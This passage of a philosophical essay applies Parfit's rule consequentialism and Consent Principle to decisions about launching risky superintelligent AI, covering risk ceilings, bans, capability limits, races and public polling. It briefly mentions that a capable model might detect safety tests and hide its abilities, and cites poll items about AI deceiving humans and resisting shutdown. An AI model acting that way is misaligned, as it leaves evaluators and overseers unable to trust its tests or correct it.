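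Aaronson's figure is for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it may presumably take the same risk with the next, and so may its rivals. The chance of surviving 34 such releases is 0.98³⁴, or 50.3%. After 35 it is 49.3%, so extinction would be more likely than survival. This holds even if the risks aren't independent, as long as each release has a 2% chance of killing us given that we survived the earlier ones.

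Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it, unlike the fixed odds of dice. If developers learn from each release how to make the next one safer, the total risk may stay low. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats 2% as a fact about AI. But a rule that permits a 2% risk every time does not require developers to get the risk below 2%.

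A fixed ceiling can even permit more risk than a calculation of expected value would. Suppose everyone has forty years left, and releases follow each other quickly, each adding one year of life with a 2% risk of extinction. The first nine releases raise life expectancy, the tenth leaves it unchanged, and every later one lowers it. Someone who wanted to maximize expected years would stop after nine, at a total risk of about 17%. Under the ceiling, developers could continue, and after 35 releases people could expect 0.493 × 75 years, or about 37, which is less than the 40 they would have had with no releases.

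A better rule would limit the total risk. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. Someone would then have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies, which no company can do by itself.

Someone also has to estimate the risk. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that it is small before they release a system, and he thinks they have not yet done so. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model might detect the tests and hide what it can do. If each developer decides for itself whether its risk is below the ceiling, the most optimistic one will again decide for everybody.

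### Never launching

A permanent ban is simpler because nobody has to estimate a probability, though people could still disagree about which systems could kill everyone. Its main disadvantage is that we would give up the benefits of AI even if developers later found a way to make it very safe. In the example of the five developers, never launching is worse than either the rule that requires a majority to agree or the rule that requires all five to agree.

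A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. This is a serious drawback, but any rule that limits launches, including one that requires authorization, needs some enforcement.

A temporary ban would give up less. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they think people can slow it down enough to prepare for it.

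A permanent ban would be the optimific rule if nobody could ever make these systems safe enough, or if any rule that allowed exceptions would eventually permit a dangerous launch. The second possibility is quite realistic, since companies would press for exceptions and might control most of the evidence. If neither is true, people who need a cure would have strong reasons to reject a permanent ban in favor of a rule that allows safe launches.

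### Limits that loosen over time

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, propose a rule that would allow more capable systems in stages. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, they argue that AI developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, which are that superintelligence should be subject to "evolving limits" on how smart it becomes, and that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each new threshold.

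Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people themselves become more capable. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They worry that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond our understanding.

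This works like a ceiling on risk, but it limits what a system can do instead of the probability that it will kill us. That is an advantage if capability is easier to measure than that probability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes his idea that developers should commit to common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

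Anthropic responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. A limit would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

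There is good evidence for the first of these worries. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish the trained weights. Capability rose about half as fast among those with the same perplexity as among the best of these models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. They note that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably make it look worse at predicting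 ordinary text.

Even with a better measure, someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company could adopt the limits on its own. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which seems too harsh, since a company that kept such a commitment would sometimes have to stop. But a company that wants to launch is a poor judge of whether its own safeguards are good enough.

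Karpf raised this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) in September, when Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation, including risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These measures are closer to outside verification, but auditors protect the public only if someone can act on what they find.

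The third rule seems the most likely of the four to be optimific, provided that the people who verify and authorize launches are independent, can refuse permission, and keep track of the total risk. Unlike a permanent ban, it allows safe launches, and it does not leave the decision to the most optimistic developer. But regulators also make mistakes, and a system that required too many approvals would block many safe launches. In the table, two-thirds of safe launches never happen if all five developers must agree.

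Some people would die before approval came. But if the rule made things go best, they could rationally choose it for the same reason that Blue could choose principles under which she dies young. Public authorization may also matter as a form of consent, but in this argument it counts only if it leads to better decisions.

### When a rival will not follow the rule

Suppose two developers could each launch today with a 10% risk of extinction, or both wait two years and reduce the risk to 2%. Each believes that if it waits, the other will launch a worse system with a 15% risk, so it launches first. Each does what has the highest expected value given what it expects of the other, but both would have preferred the 2% risk, which they could have had by accepting a rule against launching early and trusting each other to keep it.

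But only one of them might accept the rule. Kantians and rule consequentialists are often criticized for telling us to act as if we lived in an ideal world. If everyone gave up violence, things would go very well, but if only some people did, the rest could do whatever they liked to those who had.

Parfit discussed these ideal-world objections in *On What Matters*. Part of his answer was that rules can be conditional. People could accept a rule against violence that allows limited force in defense against attackers. But a conditional rule could also tell us to avoid violence unless someone else uses it, and then to kill as many people as possible. If everyone followed this rule, nobody would ever use violence, so it would seem as good as the sensible one. Parfit therefore came to think that we should also ask what would happen if fewer people accepted a rule.

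The same test would rule out the principle that developers should wait unless a rival launches, and may then do whatever they want. That principle would work perfectly if everyone followed it, but could be disastrous if one developer did not. A better rule would cover what developers should do about a rival that refuses to wait. They could help governments stop it, share safety research with it, or perhaps launch first if outsiders agreed that this would reduce the total risk.

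Launching first reduces the risk only if it prevents the rival's launch or makes it much safer. In the example, if the rival launches anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of survival is 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85), compared with 85% if only the rival launches. So a developer who cites a race to justify launching must show that its system would have one of these effects.

A developer must also consider how its decision affects later races. Hooker reports that Parfit discussed people who threaten to kill many others unless we kill a few. Parfit thought it might be wrong to give in, because that would encourage more threats. Similarly, a developer that launches because its rivals will could encourage more launches, since its rivals then have more reason to expect it to launch next time and can use the same excuse.

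### Why the best rule need not collapse

Suppose that in some case, following a rule against unauthorized launches would have worse results than breaking it. We could apparently improve the rule by adding an exception for that case, and then for every other case in which breaking it would do more good. The rule would then require us to do whatever has the best results, and rule consequentialism would collapse into act consequentialism. If rule consequentialists refuse to add these exceptions, critics call them incoherent for insisting on a rule that makes results worse.

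Hooker notes that from about the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s most philosophers thought this dilemma was devastating. We can answer its first half by judging a rule by what happens when people accept it, including the mistakes they make in applying it. If developers could launch without authorization whenever that would do more good, they would launch whenever they *believed* it would. In the example of the five developers, this would turn a gain of 8.3 years per person into a loss of 3.4. The exception would make the rule worse, so the best rule does not include it.

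Hooker answers the charge of incoherence by suggesting that a rule consequentialist's basic moral motive could be to act in ways that are impartially defensible, rather than to produce as much good as possible. A rule consequentialist with that motive could refuse to break a good rule without contradicting herself. Parfit answers similarly by appealing to the Kantian formula.

Some exceptions are still justified. Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do so. If an asteroid were going to destroy the Earth next month and only an unapproved AI system could deflect it, a rule that forbade launching that system would not make things go best.

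An exception for disasters is dangerous here because developers could use it to defend almost any launch. They could say that millions of people will die of disease, or that a reckless rival will launch first. The best version of the exception would probably let someone other than the developer decide whether there is a disaster to prevent, at least when there is time to ask. It could give more leeway to people who want to stop a launch, such as an engineer who breaks a promise to keep her employer's secrets so she can warn the public about a dangerous system. If she is wrong, she may cause a delay, whereas a developer who wrongly launches may kill everyone.

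### A good reason to break the best rule

Portmore argues in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* that rule consequentialists must sometimes demand acts that people don't have sufficient reason to do. This is worse for Parfit than a case in which people could rationally either keep a rule or break it, because people who lack sufficient reason to keep the rule have decisive reason to act wrongly.

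Suppose a developer has a safe system that would save millions of lives. The regulator refuses to authorize it because of a mistake in the paperwork, and nobody can correct the mistake before many patients die. The developer's personal and impartial reasons both favor launching. If the fact that launching would be wrong adds no further reason against it, the developer has decisive reason to break the best rule.

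Portmore thinks such conflicts force Parfit either to give up rule consequentialism, and with it the Triple Theory, or to admit that morality matters less than he believed. If we can have decisive reason to act wrongly, we could ignore whether our acts are wrong and ask only what we have sufficient reason to do.

Parfit could answer that an act's wrongness sometimes gives us a further reason not to do it. He could also say that the example assumes knowledge that developers rarely have. A developer that is mistaken about its system may feel just as certain as one that is right, and if it launches without permission, others may feel free to do the same. These replies suggest that cases like Portmore's are uncommon, but they don't rule them out.

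The objection matters less for a government choosing which rule to enforce. The government can have good reason to punish every unauthorized launch, even if a few developers would have good reason to go ahead. But the objection is still a problem when nobody can stop a developer from launching, because the best rule may then give the developer no sufficient reason to hold back.

### How far the rule works like a constraint

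A rule against unauthorized launches is what McNaughton and Rawling call a "quasi" constraint. It can forbid a launch even if the developer has correctly calculated that the expected value is positive.

But the rule would change if the general facts changed. Suppose scientists invented a test that measured the risk from any AI system exactly, and every developer used it honestly. Collective authorization might then add nothing but delay, so the optimific rule would no longer require it. Or suppose engineered diseases became so dangerous that humanity was unlikely to survive another decade without advanced AI. The optimific rule might then permit much riskier launches than it does today. In both cases, someone who believes in a constraint against endangering people without their agreement could say that developers still wrong the people they endanger.

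A consequentialist could try to strengthen the protection by treating some acts as bad in themselves. According to Hooker, the third volume of *On What Matters* considers a form of act consequentialism on which breaking a promise or coercing someone is bad apart from its effects. We could add to these acts exposing people to serious risks without their agreement. But on this theory, a large enough benefit can outweigh the badness of an act, for example if harming an innocent person is the only way to save very many others. The benefits that developers expect from AI are so large that they might easily outweigh the badness of exposing people to the risk. In the end, Parfit preferred rule consequentialism to this theory.

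A rule's dependence on the facts is not always a weakness. OpenAI's leaders want their limits to loosen as safety improves, and few people would want to keep a strict limit on AI that had stopped protecting anyone. But under this approach, public authorization is required only as a safety measure, so if launches became just as safe without it, the rule would no longer give developers any reason to seek it.

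## Whether people's actual refusal matters

A public vote might lead to safer decisions about AI, but many people would want one because they think it is wrong for a company to risk their lives after they have told it not to. Parfit's Consent Principle seems to ignore such refusals, because it concerns what people could rationally accept, whatever they actually say. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested an argument to Parfit that would make actual refusal decisive.

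### Persson's argument

Parfit imagines a rapist who claims that his victim could have rationally consented to sex with him. Even if this were true, it would not justify the rape, because she did not in fact consent. And she could not have rationally consented to his having sex with her *without* her consent.

Persson's argument extends this thought to everything we might do to people:

1. It is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent.
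2. People could not rationally consent to being treated in any way without their consent.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not or would not consent.

The argument's first premise is the Consent Principle, which Parfit defends, and its conclusion is the Veto Principle, which he rejects. If the argument works, anyone who accepts the Consent Principle must also accept the Veto Principle. Under the Veto Principle, it would be wrong for rescuers to save Black's life in Earthquake if you refused to lose your leg, and wrong for any company to launch a dangerous AI system while even one person objected.

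Parfit agrees that it often matters morally whether people consent at the time. But he finds the second premise confusing, since nobody could rationally give and refuse consent at the same moment. He therefore separates the two in time. On his revised principle, an act is wrong unless everyone it affects could rationally have agreed to it beforehand and *unconditionally*, giving up the right to withdraw their consent later.

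This condemns almost all rape. People could seldom rationally agree in advance to sex that they would be refusing when it happened, because whether they consent at the time greatly affects the nature of the act. Losing a leg is different, because changing your mind would not make the loss much worse for you. Suppose the rescuers have started to free Black and stopping would be dangerous. You could rationally tell them to go ahead even if you later change your mind. You could also rationally refuse, or agree only if you can withdraw, but Parfit needs to show only that unconditional consent would be rational.

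This is a good answer to Persson, whose second premise has to be true of every act. But it also commits Parfit to the view that refusal is sometimes decisive, even when the person would have had sufficient reason to agree. To apply the revised principle to AI, we have to decide whether refusing a risk of extinction is more like refusing sex or refusing to lose a leg.

### Consenting in advance to a gamble on AI

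If an AI system kills everyone, a woman who protested against the launch loses as many years of life as she would have lost if she had agreed to it, and her children die either way. Her refusal makes the catastrophe no worse for her, so the case seems to be like that of the leg. If she could rationally accept the risk at all, she could apparently accept it unconditionally. There is also a practical reason to make her consent binding, since nobody may be able to switch off a superintelligent system once it is running.

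Before the launch, however, she has a good reason to keep the right to withdraw, because the evidence may change. Suppose that a successful launch would add five years to her life, a failed one would take away forty, and the estimated risk of failure is 5%. The company has one more round of tests to run, with a 90% chance of lowering the estimated risk to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 41%. She can expect to gain 2.75 years if the company launches whatever the tests show, and 4.1 years if bad results would stop the launch.

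An unconditional agreement is therefore better for her than no launch, but worse than an agreement that lapses if the tests go badly. The same is true of nearly everyone else, so when a company could offer the conditional agreement, hardly anybody has sufficient reason to accept the unconditional one. People also have reason to insist that someone they trust can stop the launch for them. This does not mean that each person should have her own right to withdraw, since one nervous person could then stop a launch after excellent results.

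In the argument so far, refusal matters only because it can improve the odds. Many people think it is also wrong in itself to expose someone to such a risk against her will. In July 1945, the physicists of the Manhattan Project detonated the first atomic bomb. Häggström recounts that their own report found it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but recommended further work. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but we can still think that a few people had no right to take that chance for everybody. A private company seems to have even less right to take such a chance, since its owners would profit if it succeeded.

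On this view, the company wrongs a person who refuses as soon as it launches the system, even if the system turns out to be harmless. Her advance consent could not cover this wrong, because she objects to the company's having the power to decide whether she lives, and unconditional consent would give it that power permanently. In this respect, a forced gamble is more like rape than like the loss of a leg, because her agreement changes what the company is doing to her.

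Parfit would ask what reason she has to care so much about this, apart from her belief that it is wrong. She could reply that she values control over her own life, as White might value control over her own body. This seems a real reason, but I doubt it is decisive. If a person could rationally give up her life to save a million strangers, she could surely give up her say in a decision to save them. So Parfit's revised principle probably permits a company to launch a system over people's objections, if the launch would do others enough good and no less intrusive option would do as much.

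### Votes instead of vetoes

Häggström compares Sam Altman of OpenAI with a taxi driver who comes to a drawbridge that has started to open. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Altman, by contrast, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

Häggström doesn't conclude that everyone must agree. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who has examined the effects of extending medicine's rule of informed consent to large engineering projects. Giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would stop the technological progress that has made us richer. But Hansson thinks we shouldn't call an arrangement without a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt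 out".

Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. He thinks it would be an injustice against all of us if AI companies went ahead without clear democratic approval, even if nothing went wrong, because success would also disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society. His complaint is broader than one about extinction, since the makers of a perfectly safe system might still have no right to impose it on everybody.

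He wants elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters understand it, and he saw none in 2025. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI data centers had become a prominent issue in major American races by October 2026. But voting on data centers is different from voting on the risk of extinction, and most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections.

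In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that companies should have the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before they build superintelligence. No institution could hold such a vote today. Even if one could, a 60% majority would expose 3.2 billion people to a risk they had voted against, so Hansson would still not call the result informed consent. The best defense of majority rule here is probably that people can't make this choice separately, because nobody can opt out of the risk if a company launches or get the benefits if it doesn't.

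In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized a public statement that makes a similar demand. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories beyond the celebrities and officials it named, and tens of thousands of people eventually signed.

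Because these are separate conditions, a system that scientists agreed was safe would still need public support. This gives people's agreement more weight than it had in the argument for the optimific rule, where it mattered only if it led to better decisions. But the statement leaves open how much support is "strong" and which public has to give it. Scher and colleagues quote the statement and describe an international agreement that could carry it out, run by a council whose first members would be the United States and China. This might be the quickest way to stop a race, but most of humanity would have no vote in either country.

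### When overriding people is paternalistic

Häggström thinks that Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He anticipates the defense that people who reject the gamble are confused and that their true preferences are closer to what Bostrom's model assumes, and he calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes accepting a 95% chance that everyone is killed in order to give people very long lives.

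The charge of elitism is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, who never proposed launching AI over people's objections. But it is a good objection to anyone who uses his thresholds to claim that the public has, in effect, agreed.

An AI launch that most people refuse also differs from Parfit's main example, Earthquake. In Earthquake, the rescuers override your refusal for the sake of Black, who wants them to save her. If only a few people refuse a launch, the company can likewise say that it is overriding them for the sake of everyone else. But if most people refuse, the company is overriding them largely for their own good, to give them extra years of life that they have turned down because of the risk. Parfit grants that his principle may be too paternalistic when an act affects only one person, and a launch that nearly everyone refuses is closer to that case than to Earthquake.

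The comparison isn't exact. A dying woman who wants a cure is still in Black's position, and she keeps her claim even if she is outvoted. Nobody can ask young children or people who have not been born, either. But the more people refuse, the weaker a developer's case for overriding them for the sake of others.

### How much risk people say they would accept

A survey of 933 Australians, reported in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, comes closest to measuring people's actual refusal. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by twenty years. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay.

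The half who refuse are far more cautious than they would be if they were simply maximizing their life expectancy. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who has forty years left and counts every year equally should accept a risk of up to 33% to gain another twenty. Even on the steepest curve in the discussion of Bostrom's model, where years beyond the next forty are nearly worthless, she should accept a risk of up to 1.6%. The gamble would be even more attractive if the catastrophe killed fewer people.

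Four out of five Australians also favor a delay that, if AI's benefits are as large as Bostrom supposes, would shorten the lives of people alive today by about 35 years on average. If people would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch, launching now at a 5% risk would give those alive today an average of 1,330 years, while waiting ten years to reduce the risk to 0.5% would give them about 1,295. Probably few of those Australians were imagining benefits on that scale.

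The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked Americans more directly whether companies should build superintelligence, surveying 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. According to the Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, 34% said that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

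Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, overstated this result when he said in the institute's announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 16% of adults as willing to let companies develop superhuman AI, either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16% as ambiguous. The 64% who want proof of safety or a permanent ban are still a clear majority.

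*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reported that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

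People's answers vary with the options a poll offers, so a politician could cite polls for either pausing AI or slowing it down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill in Congress that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. But when Quinnipiac offered four possible speeds for AI development, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

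### What a poll can show about rational consent

None of these surveys shows that people *could not* rationally consent, since even if everyone refused, they might also have had sufficient reason to accept. Answering a poll also isn't consent or refusal in Parfit's act-affecting sense, because companies can ignore the answers.

Polls can still be evidence about people's reasons. If half of Australians refuse a gamble that would greatly raise their life expectancy, they may be responding to something the calculation omits. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that people may accept a greater risk of their own death than of humanity's, since someone who dies can leave children behind. People who care about future generations could easily have sufficient reason to refuse a 1% risk of extinction, especially if waiting would reduce it.

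But refusals don't always reflect good reasons. In *My hobby*, a blogger called nablatheta describes paying a polling company to ask Americans unusual questions. In one poll, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Those who had doubts often mentioned overpopulation and inequality, but the answers hardly changed when nablatheta asked people to assume both problems were solved, so these may not have been the real objections. Only 39% thought it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much, after inflation. It is hard to believe that the rest had decisive reasons against this.

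In the same polls, 6% thought that building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% a bad one. Many people seem to want what Bostrom hopes superintelligence will provide, but not superintelligence itself. In the Bryson Gillette survey, too, 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to. People who want the benefits could refuse because they think the risk is too high or hope to get the benefits more safely, so a developer who called them irrational for refusing the means could be wrong.

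Parfit's test assumes that people know the relevant facts, so it would help to know whether better-informed people refuse less. In the Bryson Gillette survey, they seem to refuse more. Of those who scored highest on questions about what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But people earned points for believing that AI can already deceive humans and resist being shut down, so the scores may partly reflect how worried people already were. People who work in AI, who presumably also know a lot about it, were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. That group was probably small, and its members have a stake in whether AI development is restricted.

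People may also not hold these views firmly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% see nothing they can do about it, but they may also have answered a question they had hardly considered. Americans and Australians together make up less than 5% of the world's population, so these polls are weak evidence about whether most of the people at risk would refuse.

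### When a few people decide for everyone

If the public and the people who build AI had similar values, it might matter less that nobody had asked the public. *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that the two groups' values are very different. It claims that many influential people in AI companies accept or lean toward total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total well-being of all sentient beings. If AI systems became sentient and could be much happier than we are, a utilitarian might think it best to give them most of the world's resources, or even to let them replace us.

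The essay describes a case in which people's actual refusal would matter. The public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge, but utilitarians inside a company think that AI systems would make better decisions and produce much more happiness. They release the systems anyway, accepting some risk of human extinction. The essay calls their influence an insider threat and suggests that the government should block it once AI research depends less on individual people.

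The evidence for this threat is rather thin. The essay cites one person's estimate, by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us. To show that utilitarians have influence at the top, the essay relies mainly on friendships, marriages and past ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Neither the estimate nor these ties show what anyone would do after losing a vote, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. A utilitarian could also answer that, on her own theory, she shouldn't override democratic decisions because doing so usually turns out badly.

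The worry about a few people deciding for everyone applies even if they aren't utilitarians. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a handful of political leaders or chief executives will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition could also make them feel they have no choice. Humanity might then take a gamble that the average person would refuse, even if everyone involved meant well.

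The Consent Principle might not protect the public in the essay's example. If happy AI systems count in the same way that future people do in Parfit's later work, and there could be trillions of these systems, even someone who gave each one a millionth of the weight she gives herself could rationally accept a large risk for their sake. The insiders could then claim that everyone who voted against them could rationally have consented.

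The insiders would find it harder to justify overruling a public vote under the Kantian Contractualist Formula. A principle that lets insiders do this whenever they expect better results would also apply to insiders who are wrong about what makes AI systems happy, or about whether those systems are conscious. The most confident group in any company could then decide for everyone, and its mistake might be permanent. Things would almost certainly go better if people accepted a principle requiring insiders to respect the vote and try to persuade the public to change its mind.
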